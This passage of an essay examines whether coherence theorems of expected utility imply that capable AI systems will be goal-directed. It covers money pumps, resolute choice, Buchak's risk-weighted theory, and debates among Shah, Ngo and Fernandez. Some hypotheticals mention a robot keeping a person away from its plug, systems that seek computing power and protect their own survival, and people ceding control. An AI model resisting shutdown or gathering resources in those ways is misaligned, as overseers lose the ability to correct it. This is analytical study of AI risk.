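| Naive | Pays one penny on heads and two on tails, for nothing | Refuses the lock, then moves to A after tails |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing and stays at A | Pays a penny to keep B |
| Resolute | Pays a penny and gets B | Pays nothing and keeps B |

The naive player loses a penny or more in the first game, and the sophisticated player loses a penny in the second. The resolute player avoids both losses while keeping preferences that no utility function over money can represent.

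### What is wrong with keeping to a plan?

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that independence follows from two conditions on choices made over time. *Dynamic consistency* requires an agent to carry out the plans it makes. *Consequentialism*, which here has nothing to do with ethics, requires its choice at any point to depend only on what can still happen. The resolute player satisfies the first condition and violates the second, because her choice after tails depends on what would have happened on heads. Consequentialism is closely related to separability, the assumption that an agent violates when it remembers the options it has turned down.

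Defenders of independence reply that consequentialism is hard to give up. Once the coin has landed, the player can get a sure million for a penny, and she prefers a sure million to 1B. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers the possible explanations for why she would refuse it and rejects them all.

If she still prefers the sure million but sticks to the plan, she is acting against her all-things-considered preference when she chooses, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. If she changed her preferences when she made the plan, she avoided the loss by abandoning the preferences she was supposed to be defending, so the pump still counts against them. She may instead have made herself unable to move the switch, but the original game did not include that option at the start, and in a game that did, the dealer could charge more for it than it was worth to her.

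The remaining explanation is that she cares about keeping to the plan, so she sees getting the million after breaking her plan as a different outcome from just getting the million. Gustafsson grants that this would block the money pump, but he asks why she should care, since whatever made the plan a good one depended on a risk that is now over. He compares caring about the plan to caring about a sunk cost.

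*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) reaches a similar verdict. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. It argues that whether an action is rational depends on the choice at hand, not on the whole series of choices.

The last explanation has a serious defence. According to Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a risk that an agent has already borne still matters, even if the bad outcome didn't happen. On this view, the player after tails is in a different position from someone who is simply offered 1A or 1B. She has just come through an even chance of getting nothing, and she may sensibly treat 1B as the remainder of the gamble she chose. Her present preference takes account of that risk, so choosing 1B doesn't go against her preference.

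For example, a parent with one car to give and two children might rather toss a coin than simply give the car to either child. The daughter wins the toss. If the parent considered only what could still happen, they would face the same choice as before and toss again, and so on forever. Most parents would instead give her the car, because the son has had his chance.

Benja Fallenstein answered this in a 2012 post defending expected utility, which *On The Independence Axiom* discusses. If the parent cares about fairness, then "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the car" are different outcomes, and once we describe them fully the parent doesn't violate independence. This seems right about the car. But the same reply would make the player with the switch an expected-utility maximiser too, though over outcomes that include the risks she has run. Gustafsson can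 resist this only by saying that some preferences over such outcomes are irrational, which he acknowledges goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

### A worked-out rival

Yudkowsky wrote that expected utility has only a "scattering of academic competitors". One of them is risk-weighted expected utility, a detailed theory of rational choice defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It allows an agent to care more about the worse possibilities than their probabilities alone would warrant. Buchak compares this with preferring a world in which people are more equal, even if the total wellbeing is smaller. Someone may likewise prefer a choice whose possible outcomes are more equal, even if they are worse on average.

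An agent following this theory values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome. For each better outcome, the agent then adds the improvement in utility over the next-worse outcome, multiplied by a weight, *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent's weights are smaller than the probabilities, except that certainty still has a weight of 1.

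For illustration, let *r*(*p*) = *p*/(2 − *p*), and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.2.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 0.818 × 1.2 = 0.98 |
| 2A | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 2B | 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54 | 0.290 × 1.2 = 0.35 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose B both times. The cautious agent applies one formula to both choices and picks 1A and 2B, as most people do. Some weightings, such as squaring the probabilities, would not produce this switch, because halving the chances would then shrink the values of A and B by the same factor.

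Buchak's theory tells an agent how to rank gambles, but not how to act when a choice comes in stages, so the agent must still be naive, sophisticated or resolute. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) uses this gap to argue against her. The argument relies on a principle she accepts, that a gamble becomes worse if every prize in it becomes slightly worse and the chances stay the same.

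With Yudkowsky's numbers, the argument runs as follows. The dealer rolls a die. On a one or a two, the player gets 1B unless she pays a penny for 1A. On any other number, she gets 2A unless she pays a penny for 2B. With the common preferences, she will pay whatever the die shows. Before the roll, paying every time gives her

- a 1/3 chance of $1 million;
- a 2/3 × 45% = 30% chance of $5 million;
- otherwise nothing.

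If she never pays, her chance of $5 million is 1/3 × 90% = 30%, and her chance of $1 million is 2/3 × 50% = 1/3. These are the same chances she gets by paying, so she has paid a penny for nothing. Knowing before the roll what she will do doesn't help by itself, because she can't stop herself. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds an earlier offer from the dealer to cancel the later ones for a smaller fee, which a sophisticated player will accept.

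This is strong evidence against combining Buchak's theory with sophisticated choice. It doesn't refute the theory combined with resolute choice, because a resolute player would compare the two plans before the roll, see that they differ only by a penny, and never pay it.

### The argument of March 2026

*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, defends resolute choice more broadly. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found that geometry was consistent without it. Hammond's theorem shows that an agent that satisfies both of his conditions must obey independence. But dynamic consistency alone prevents exploitation, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent must obey independence to avoid being exploited.

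As an example of a naturally resolute agent, the author offers *ergodicity economics*, an approach to evaluating a series of bets by how fast wealth grows over time rather than by average wealth across possible outcomes. Suppose a fair coin toss raises the gambler's stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. On average, each toss multiplies the stake by (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, but one win and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, someone who bets everything each time has on average about 130 times the original stake, but would have about half of 1% of it after 50 wins and 50 losses. With the same wins and losses, someone who bets a quarter of their wealth each time would have nearly twice what they started with.

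A commenter replied that this doesn't require giving up independence, because someone whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth would also bet a quarter and obeys independence by definition. The author answered that in ergodicity economics the rule for evaluating bets depends on how the bets combine. When wins and losses add instead of multiplying, a gambler following ergodicity economics should ignore risk, while one with logarithmic utility stays cautious. The commenter replied that the two gamblers behave almost identically when each bet is small compared with total wealth, and that ignoring risk on large bets exposes the gambler to ruin, which is a poor way to maximise long-run growth. The author didn't really resolve this. Another commenter observed that any agent that obeys independence also sticks to its plans, so the example needed to show an agent keeping to a plan that it would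 reject if it reconsidered.

The author's defence of Allais's choices also has a problem. He argues that people can bear more risk when they have a safety net. But a commenter noticed that people do the reverse in Allais's original version. They take the safe option when the rest of the gamble pays a million, and the risky one when it pays nothing.

In the best reply to the post as a whole, EJT pointed out that sophisticated choosers can be exploited, which led the author to add a correction. He also noted that most rank-dependent theories, with the exception of Buchak's, are meant to describe how people choose, not how they ought to. Finally, he argued, following Gustafsson, that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or replace them. The author replied that such an agent has always preferred the best whole course of events, so carrying out the plan neither changes its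 preferences nor goes against them.

I think this escapes the dilemma, but it makes the disagreement about independence smaller than it first appears. If the agent ranks whole plans, we can ask whether its ranking of plans obeys independence, and the money pumps with the switch give no reason to think that it must or must not.

### Which kind of chooser would a capable system be?

A capable AI system is unlikely to be naive. A person can predict that the naive player will lose two cents, so on Yudkowsky's argument a more capable system could predict it too.

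Sophisticated choice is also unstable if the system can commit itself. The sophisticated player will pay for a lock, so a system that could lock its own future behaviour for free would do so. This may be easier for software than for people, since a program could follow a policy that it or its developers fixed in advance. Gustafsson's objection that a dealer could make the commitment too expensive matters less here than in an argument about rationality. As with preferential gaps, its importance depends on how often a system would meet such a dealer, and such meetings might be rare.

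Another line of research would lead towards resolute choice for different reasons. In 2009 a post called *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* noted that the axiom does not seem to make sense for *indexical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about who or where one is rather than what the world is like. According to a comment by its author under the March 2026 post, this helped lead to *updateless decision theory*. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it has made any observations, and keeps caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Scott Garrabrant concluded in 2022 that expected utility maximisation was therefore a mistake, since every argument he knew for it assumes that agents stop caring about those possibilities. One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that an updateless agent still has a utility function and maximises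 it when it picks a policy. The original version of updateless decision theory used expected utility, though its author called this a placeholder for some kinds of uncertainty.

Obeying independence has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on exploitation. An expected-utility maximiser can reconsider at every step and will still do what it planned, so naive, sophisticated and resolute choice all lead it to the same actions. A resolute agent with Allais's preferences needs to remember its plan and know when the plan began. It should refuse the sure million after tails if it started planning before the coin toss, but take the million if somebody switched it on just after the toss. This added complexity may be why a designer would prefer independence, but it isn't a sure loss.

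Bales accepts that there is an exploitability argument for independence and thinks it plausibly applies to advanced AI too. However, he notes that such arguments might rest on assumptions that hold for rational agents but not for machines. Consequentialism could be one such assumption, since a competent system could still take account of risks it has already run. The second link of the defence, that whatever avoids sure losses acts as an expected-utility maximiser, therefore needs a further premise about how the system makes choices over time.

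As with continuity, a failure of independence should do little to reassure anyone worried about AI risk. All three players want more money, and the resolute player, who violates independence most successfully, pursues it by making a plan and sticking to it. Independence concerns how an agent weighs risks, and an agent can pursue the same outcomes whether it weighs them in Buchak's way or Yudkowsky's.

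## Does maximising expected utility rule out any behaviour?

Describing outcomes more fully makes the parent with the car count as an expected-utility maximiser, and the same is true of the player with the switch. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this works for any system, however it behaves. If he is right, the third link of the defence fails even if the second holds, because maximising expected utility would not distinguish a system with goals from one without them.

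Shah separated two reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals. The first is that we can infer it just from knowing they are intelligent, and the second is that humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals. His post disputes only the first, which the defence needs in order to answer the charge about definitions.

### A utility function for any policy

A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's next action after every possible history. For any policy, Shah defines a utility function that assigns 1 to each step where the system follows the policy and 0 to every other step. A system that always follows its policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises this function.

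This is easiest to see with a utility function that assigns 1 to each whole history in which the system follows its policy throughout and 0 to the rest. A robot that acts twice, each time either twitching or staying still, has four possible histories. Each of the three robots below has its own utility function over them.

| History | Robot that only twitches | Robot that twitches, then stops | Robot that never moves |
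|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, twitch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twitch, still | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Still, twitch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still, still | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In each column one history has a utility of 1, and it is the one that robot brings about.

The result is the same when chance is involved. Suppose a lamp comes on between the two steps half the time, and a robot always twitches at the first step but twitches at the second only if the lamp is lit. Of the eight possible histories, "twitch, lamp lit, twitch" and "twitch, lamp dark, still" have a utility of 1, and the other six have a utility of 0. The robot always produces a history with a utility of 1, so its expected utility is 1. Under the same utility function, a robot that twitched at both steps regardless of the lamp would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

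Shah gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action beginning with the letter "A", and an agent whose action after each history was picked at random. He leaves "goal-directed" as an intuitive notion, by which none of the three has a goal. Yet each maximises expected utility, and there is no obvious way to exploit any of them. One commenter called this kind of construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that Shah misses a connection between the two ideas. It adds that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function of this kind.

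A co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out that the version that awards a point at each step needs a small fix. Suppose the twitching robot's battery is nearly flat. If it twitches now, it earns 1 point and the run ends. If it plugs itself in now, it earns 0, but it can then twitch ten times and earn 10. Maximising the function therefore means plugging in, which this robot doesn't do. The fix is to award no more points once the system has departed from its policy. Shah agreed, and explained that he had assumed runs never end, in which case either version works.

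Shah argues that even systems like these could be intelligent, which makes them relevant to the question about capable AI. A system might contain a part that predicts very accurately how the world will develop and what each action would do, but has no influence on how the system acts. If someone says this isn't intelligence because the predictions serve no purpose, they have made goals part of the definition of intelligence. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is because of what people want from AI, not because maximising expected utility rules it out.

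Some readers worried that a twitching robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that a robot trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat, but that his robot isn't trying to do anything. He liked one reader's suggestion to think of it as a random number generator wired to motors. If it broke down, the utility function fitted to its behaviour would be one that favours breaking down at that moment.

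Another commenter offered a less contrived function, in which a twitch at step *t* is worth 1/3ᵗ. Each twitch is then worth twice as much as all the later ones together (for the first, 1 against 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2), so a maximiser of this function never gives up a twitch now to protect later ones. A third function counts every twitch equally. All three fit a robot that twitches undisturbed, but they don't all predict the same behaviour when somebody walks over to unplug it. A robot that counts every twitch equally has a reason to stop twitching for a moment and keep the person away from the plug, while a robot with either of the other two functions would carry on twitching. Whether the robot is dangerous depends on which function is right, and we can't tell that from its behaviour so far.

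### Apples at one o'clock and apples at three

The same treatment works on the cycles that the defence uses as its standard example of incoherence. Bales describes a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This is the pizza cycle with fruit, and the trader seems to have paid three pence for nothing. But the circle closes only if an apple at the start and an apple at the end count as the same thing. An observer can instead date the fruit, for instance with these utilities:

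| Time | Apple | Banana | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a penny is worth 0.01, making all three trades yields 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout yields 1, so a trader with these utilities should make the trades.

Many ordinary preferences depend on the time. Someone can reasonably want porridge in the morning and soup in the evening. The time-dependent preference for carrots looks more contrived, but expected utility theory has no rule that forbids it while permitting the one for soup.

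Bales explains that expected utility theory leaves both an agent's utilities and its credences open, so an observer can choose either to fit what the agent did. Fixing the utilities alone does not rule out behaviour that seems to conflict with them. A man who hates getting wet and walks into a downpour without an umbrella still maximises expected utility if he is certain that the sky is clear. Bales concludes that we can't infer anything about how an AI system will act just from knowing that it will act as if it maximised expected utility.

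The problem is older than the debate about AI. Bales traces it to the philosophers Philip Pettit, in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), and John Broome, in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993). Shah later recommended *Rational Preference*, by the philosopher James Dreier, which he found contained nearly all the technical content of his own post.

Dreier considers a woman who chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. Her preferences look circular, but the Y she turned down and the Y she took were available at different times and probably differed in other ways. They also differ if the description of an option includes the alternatives to it. Dreier calls this *fine individuation*, and he warns that it "threatens to trivialize the axioms", because no observable choices could then show that her preferences were intransitive. His solution is to ask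 her whether she was drawing such distinctions. If one Y was as good as another to her, she was inconsistent. Shah thought this came close to admitting that behaviour alone cannot reveal an inconsistency. The solution is also harder to apply to a machine, which may be unable to report what distinctions its choices depend on, or may report them wrongly.

Dreier also thought it misleading to advise people to maximise expected utility. If someone's preferences break the axioms, she has no utility function to maximise, and if they satisfy the axioms, she is maximising one already. In his view, the useful advice is to pay attention to the axioms.

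### What a utility function describes

In comments under his post, Shah similarly described utility functions as a compact way to write down choices. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. Recording a system's choice between every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 entries. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes contains the same information. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, so no list could cover the system's choices between them. But if those choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, 100 numbers are enough, one utility for each outcome, because the system prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

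This is a large saving, but under the theorem each of the 100 numbers can take any value, whatever the others are. The worry about advanced AI concerns how a system would rank particular outcomes, such as people staying in control and people losing it, and the theorem implies nothing about that ranking.

Shah also imagined a world without chance, in which an AI system can foresee exactly what will happen. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous would presumably think it dangerous there too. But such a world has no gambles, so the independence and continuity axioms don't apply, and the only remaining requirement is that the system rank outcomes consistently. Shah doubted that anyone could argue from that requirement alone to a catastrophe.

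This is a fair test of whether the theorem alone implies danger. A consistent ranking of pizza toppings still constrains a diner, because it stops them from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with. A consistent ranking of whole histories constrains much less. Only one history happens, so an observer sees only that the system brought about that one and not the others it could have. A ranking that puts the actual history first therefore accounts for everything the observer sees.

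Shah used the same point against a common argument for AI risk, that a capable system will look like an expected-utility maximiser and that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function could be disastrous. Since any behaviour maximises some utility function, the argument would imply that every behaviour is disastrous. Some small errors in a utility function are also harmless. For example, if a function that gives each history either 1 or 0 wrongly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the result is a stubbed toe. People fear errors about large matters, such as whether humans care that their experiences are real. Shah thinks the argument is better stated in terms of slightly wrong goals, but no coherence argument shows that a system has goals.

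### Coming back to San Francisco

A natural response is that systems should have preferences about the state of the world, not about how it got there. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considered this response and concluded that Shah was broadly right. He noted that the axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, over outcomes of which only one can occur, so they are mostly about choices that never take place. Yudkowsky's claim that capable agents will appear coherent is about behaviour that people observe over time, so to apply the axioms to it, one has to decide what counts as an outcome.

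Suppose an outcome is a complete history, which Ngo calls a world-trajectory. Then a traveller who makes Yudkowsky's circular taxi trip, starting and finishing in San Francisco, is coherent, because she prefers histories in which she goes round in a circle. Yudkowsky uses the trip as an example of incoherence, so he can't have had complete histories in mind.

Suppose instead that an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one instant, so each state has a fixed value of its own. The total value of being in a state is that fixed value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there, and a coherent agent always moves towards the highest total. This rules out paying to circle the same cities for ever when the agent could stay in one. If a day in San Francisco is worth 10 to the traveller, a day in San Jose 6 and a day in Berkeley 5, she averages 7 a day, less the fares, by circling,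 and gets 10 a day by staying in San Francisco. The highest of three numbers is never below their average, so no fixed values for the cities could make endless circling worth the fares.

Ngo had three objections to this reading. The least serious was that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People's values change, sometimes through blackmail or brain damage. He accepted that a very capable AI system's values would be unlikely to change in this way, since a system that is better at getting what it values has more to lose if its values change.

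The next objection is that the reading excludes some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No single snapshot of the world would show whether she succeeded, since records may be missing or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules, or who care about acting virtuously, also care about histories more than states, and that this includes almost everyone to some extent. The AI services that Drexler proposed are another case, because limits on the time and resources a service may use are limits on how it reaches a result.

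A physicist might answer that the laws of nature are reversible, so the present state of the universe contains its whole past. Ngo replied that expectations about AI should not depend on such fine detail. If they did, preferences over states would also be preferences over histories and would have all the same problems.

His remaining objection is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. When the traveller arrives back in San Francisco, she is older, the sun has moved, and she remembers the trip. Each of her choices was therefore between new states, and she can still be coherent if she values San Francisco with those memories more than San Francisco without them. The restriction to states then rules out no more behaviour than Shah's histories did.

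In everyday life we ignore small differences between situations. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although the second time they also remember refusing. But no theorem forbids a system from caring enormously about small differences, such as the exact pattern of static on a television. Leaving memories out of the description of a state wouldn't help, because a system that visits a place it knows to be bad, learns something useful there and returns to where it started would then count as incoherent for gathering information.

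Ngo concluded that the claim about appearing coherent has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans find important, and that the usual arguments from coherence no longer apply once we do. He recommended predicting behaviour with Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead of formal coherence. He later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument. The problem with the trip to San Francisco doesn't depend much on the details of those definitions, because any account of coherence over time needs a rule for when two situations count as the same.

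### What the system would have done

One commenter on Shah's post called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility. He argued that a coherence theorem starts from a notion of resources and outcomes and produces a matching notion of maximisation, so the result is trivial only if the starting notion is trivial, such as complete histories of the universe. Limited resources are everywhere, and even the bacterium *E. coli* has to use its resources efficiently when searching for food, so he expected the theorems to yield substantive predictions about it that experiments could disprove. He also argued that rationalising behaviour by appeal to histories works less well when we know what a system would do in every situation, including those that never arise, and that we can often find this out in practice.

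We could run this test with software by starting three identical copies of a trading program at the same moment and offering each a different choice. Suppose the first picks a banana over an apple, the second a carrot over a banana, and the third an apple over a carrot. No three utilities for apple, banana and carrot fit these choices, and distinguishing the fruits by date doesn't help, because the copies share the same date and memories. The trades of a single copy could not have shown this.

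Someone could still call the program coherent by counting a banana offered alongside an apple as a different outcome from a banana offered alongside a carrot. Shah's construction does this automatically, because its histories record what the system observes, including which fruits are on offer. His utility function therefore fits a complete policy, with all its responses to situations that never come up. So the commenter's reply requires both knowledge of what the system would do and some agreement about which outcomes count as the same.

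Shah conceded more than he had to when he agreed that maximising expected utility is not a vacuous description if we know how a system would behave in situations that don't arise. He also said he might change his title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk". But he asked how anyone would use such knowledge in the argument he was attacking, which assumes only that a system is intelligent. We can't infer from that assumption what the system would do if offered a banana or a carrot. People could test a particular system and judge how coherent and goal-directed it was, but their evidence would come from the tests rather than from the assumption that it is intelligent.

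The two ended up with similar views. Shah accepted that it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource for a particular system, and that the theorems then do rule out some behaviour. The commenter agreed that coherence theorems don't show that every useful AI system must be an agent, though he still thought many readers had come away from the post thinking that the theorems seldom apply to anything real.

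### Systems that have goals anyway

If every possible system maximises some utility function, then systems with goals do too, and the objection gives no reason to think that capable AI systems will be like the twitching robot. Shah never claimed they would be. He said that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and he expected a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He later thought it more likely than he had before that deep reinforcement learning would lead to powerful AI, and he thought it would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems.

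The word "imply" in Shah's original title caused some of the disagreement. Shah meant logical implication, but one commenter pointed out that in ordinary speech "imply" often means "make likely", and suggested "entail", which the title now uses. AI Impacts accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, but treats it as a separate question whether systems that become more coherent also tend to become more goal-directed. Grace (2021) argues against Shah about what advanced AI will *tend* to be like, which his construction leaves open.

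A reviewer of the post thought that Shah had refuted something Yudkowsky never claimed. The reviewer took coherence arguments to show only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Shah replied that readers came away from Yudkowsky's essays and talks with the stronger claim, whether or not Yudkowsky had made it. Shah's objection doesn't refute the reviewer's version, but that version, like Omohundro's argument, applies only to agents that already have goals, so it doesn't answer the critics.

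## What has to be added before coherence implies goals?

Anyone can describe any system as maximising a utility function over complete histories, so inferring goals from maximisation requires a further premise. That premise must not imply that the twitching robot has goals, and critics must be able to accept it without first agreeing that capable systems have goals. Otherwise the defence only moves the assumption from the definition of intelligence to a later step.

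Defenders have proposed restricting what a system's preferences can be about, requiring its utility function to be simple, and appealing to the way developers train AI systems. Others drop the inference from coherence to goals and take the theorems to describe only systems that already have goals.

### Preferences about where things end up

Bales's fruit trader pays a penny for each of three swaps, from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple. Suppose it starts with 100 pence, cares only about what it holds at the end, and prefers more money to less when the fruit is the same. If it treats each swap as the last, accepting all three means that

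U(apple, 100) < U(banana, 99) < U(carrot, 98) < U(apple, 97).

But if the trader prefers more money, an apple and 100 pence must have a higher utility than an apple and 97 pence. No utility function of this kind can satisfy both conditions and so represent the trader's preferences.

The proof requires that the trader's utilities not depend on the time and that they rise with money. Without the first restriction, the trader may want a banana at one o'clock and a carrot at two. Without the second, it may want to get rid of its money. One reader of Shah's post thought that coherence arguments should include the claim that nobody would agree to give away unlimited dollars for nothing, and that this claim implies some degree of goal-directedness. Shah replied that no theorem forbids giving the money away. The giver might trust the recipient to spend it better, or might value the recipient's happiness.

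Restricting preferences to end points rules out more than circular trades. Suppose a delivery robot cares only about which room it finishes its shift in. From the loading bay it can go to the storeroom or the laboratory, and it always picks the storeroom. We can then predict that it will also turn towards the storeroom in a corridor that leads to both rooms, because no ranking of the rooms fits a robot that prefers the storeroom in one place and the laboratory in the other.

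If the storeroom is worth 5 to the robot, the laboratory 3 and the canteen 1, then standing in the corridor or the lobby is worth 5, because the best room the robot can reach from either is worth 5. The value of each position comes from the end points the robot can reach from it. Under Shah's construction, by contrast, the robot could turn either way in the corridor, and we could write a utility function afterwards to fit its choice.

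A robot like this is also goal-directed. If somebody locks the storeroom's main door, it will use the back entrance, provided it knows there is one. So the restriction is enough for the defence, but only because preferring some end points to others, and choosing accordingly, is most of what it means to have a goal. Coherence contributes less than it seems to, since a robot that headed for the storeroom from the loading bay and for the laboratory from the corridor would be incoherent but would still be heading for a particular place each time.

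One commenter told Shah that everything the commenter had read on the subject, including Yudkowsky's examples, seemed to be about states of the world. Shah accepted that he was criticising a claim nobody had intended, but objected that the intended claim relies on an intuition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for any set of outcomes, whether states or histories, so limiting the outcomes to states is an extra assumption.

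Another commenter suggested studying a system that is separate from its environment, in an environment that contains no record of what the system did. Shah's utility function would then have nothing to refer to. Shah asked why anyone should assume that an AI system would have preferences over the states of such an environment. He could think of reasons, such as that people will want goal-directed systems, or that optimising a system for many tasks might produce a core of general intelligence. But someone who accepts either reason already expects goal-directed behaviour and doesn't need the restriction to derive it.

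The commenter who mentioned Yudkowsky's examples also proposed a looser restriction. A system could care about how long it spends in each state, but only in proportion to the time. If it prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another, it must also prefer five hours in the first to five hours in the second. This excludes utilities that depend on when the system has each fruit, while still allowing states before the final one to matter. But it also excludes ordinary preferences, such as preferring an hour of swimming to an hour of reading but five hours of reading to five hours of swimming.

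### Simple utility functions

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah writes that he expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. This is because a function that a system explicitly represents must be fairly simple, and he thinks simple utility functions are particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour.

A function that specifies a separate action for every possible history is far from simple. After 300 steps, a system that receives one of two signals at each step could have seen any of 2³⁰⁰ histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The co-author who corrected Shah's construction argued similarly that nobody could build a system whose policy is effectively random, because the table of its responses would be larger than the universe.

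Shah agreed with the broader point but replied that one could still build the twitching robot. Its policy can be written in one line, and so can a utility function that it maximises, such as one that assigns each twitch more utility than all later twitches combined. Requiring a simple utility function therefore excludes the random policy but not the robot.

Fernandez proposed a better test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which asks whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. It might be best because it saves effort. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask which move would help it win. It might also be best because it gives the shortest description. This is not true of the twitching robot, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is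 shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which history has the highest utility for the robot, and it predicts at least as accurately.

For other systems the goal gives the shorter description. For example, a warehouse robot might always take the shortest route to its charger across a floor of 100 squares. Listing which of four directions it takes from each square on a given day needs 2 bits a square, or 200 bits. Describing the robot by its goal takes about 7 bits to identify the charger's square and, say, 500 bits for a method of finding shortest routes around the shelves. The list is shorter on the first day. But if the staff rearrange the shelves every night, each day needs a new list, and after three days the lists take 600 bits while the description by goal still takes about 507.

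The description of the twitching robot never gets longer, however long someone watches it, so adding a goal never shortens the description. The figure of 500 bits depends on the programming language, since some languages might have a route-finder built in. Fernandez notes that description lengths in two languages can differ by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the record of behaviour grows. The co-author mentioned above also recommended Laurent Orseau's paper *Agents and Devices* as an attempt to separate real agents from things that merely satisfy coherence.

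Fernandez expects most systems that pass this test to seek computing power and protect their own survival. Shah replied that the test is too broad to support an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, yet they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version about saving effort, which depends on how much the observer knows. It's weaker against the version about short descriptions, because an owner's ignorance of how a laptop works doesn't shorten any program that predicts it. One commenter defended the test by arguing that it should count mice as goal-directed even though they aren't dangerous. On this view, the danger increases with how much optimising power the system has according to the best model of it.

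Another commenter found the test hard to apply in advance. To learn whether a proposed system is best described as a maximiser, developers would have to work out how it will behave and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then they could probably directly answer the questions that worry them, such as whether the system would deceive them.

Passing the test is close to what having a goal means, so the defence can't assume without argument that capable systems will pass it. Fernandez believes that most systems more intelligent than the people observing them will pass or come close, but leaves the argument for later. Shah saw no conflict between the two posts, because he had wanted people to base their arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and Fernandez had done that.

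### Theorems about systems that already have goals

The reviewer who thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky reads the theorems as applying only to systems that already have goals, and so doesn't try to exclude the twitching robot.

Yudkowsky's demonstrations fit this reading well, since the hospital administrator wants to save lives and Alice wants fruit. His claim that almost any strong and general optimisation process would remove wasteful behaviour fits it less well, because it also covers systems that may not want anything. AI Impacts takes the intermediate position that the pressure towards coherence and goal-directedness acts on systems that already have some minimal level of goal-directedness.

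The reviewer argued that even the claim that goal-directed agents maximise expected utility has no content without further constraints on the utility function. The reviewer's preferred model of reasoning in complex environments, a variant of reinforcement learning, doesn't look like expected utility maximisation. One can force it into that form, but the result doesn't fully determine what the agent does. The reviewer concluded that researchers should look for a better mathematical setting for studying goals.

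The reviewer also argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would require sophisticated long-term plans for acting in the physical world, and that the ability to produce such plans is "almost by definition goal-directed behavior". Shah disagreed, pointing out that Google Maps can plan a route but has no tendency to gather resources or protect itself. A more capable system might likewise find plans that lead to the results people want when people carry them out.

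The reviewer thought Google Maps was a poor comparison because it works entirely within a model of the world that somebody gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own. The reviewer argued that any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world would include the fact that resources are useful. The reviewer also didn't think it matters much who carries out the plan, because people who follow a plan they don't understand become an extension of the system, and people who do understand it might as well let the system carry it out.

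This is a serious argument for expecting people to hand over control, but it doesn't show that planning ability is a goal. A system can represent that resources are useful without trying to get them unless somebody asks. If it plans routes, the people who follow them supply the tendency to reach the destination. A defender who starts with a system that can produce plans and ends with one that acts to make them succeed has changed the meaning of "competent", as Müller and Cannon worried could happen with "intelligence".

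### What training rewards

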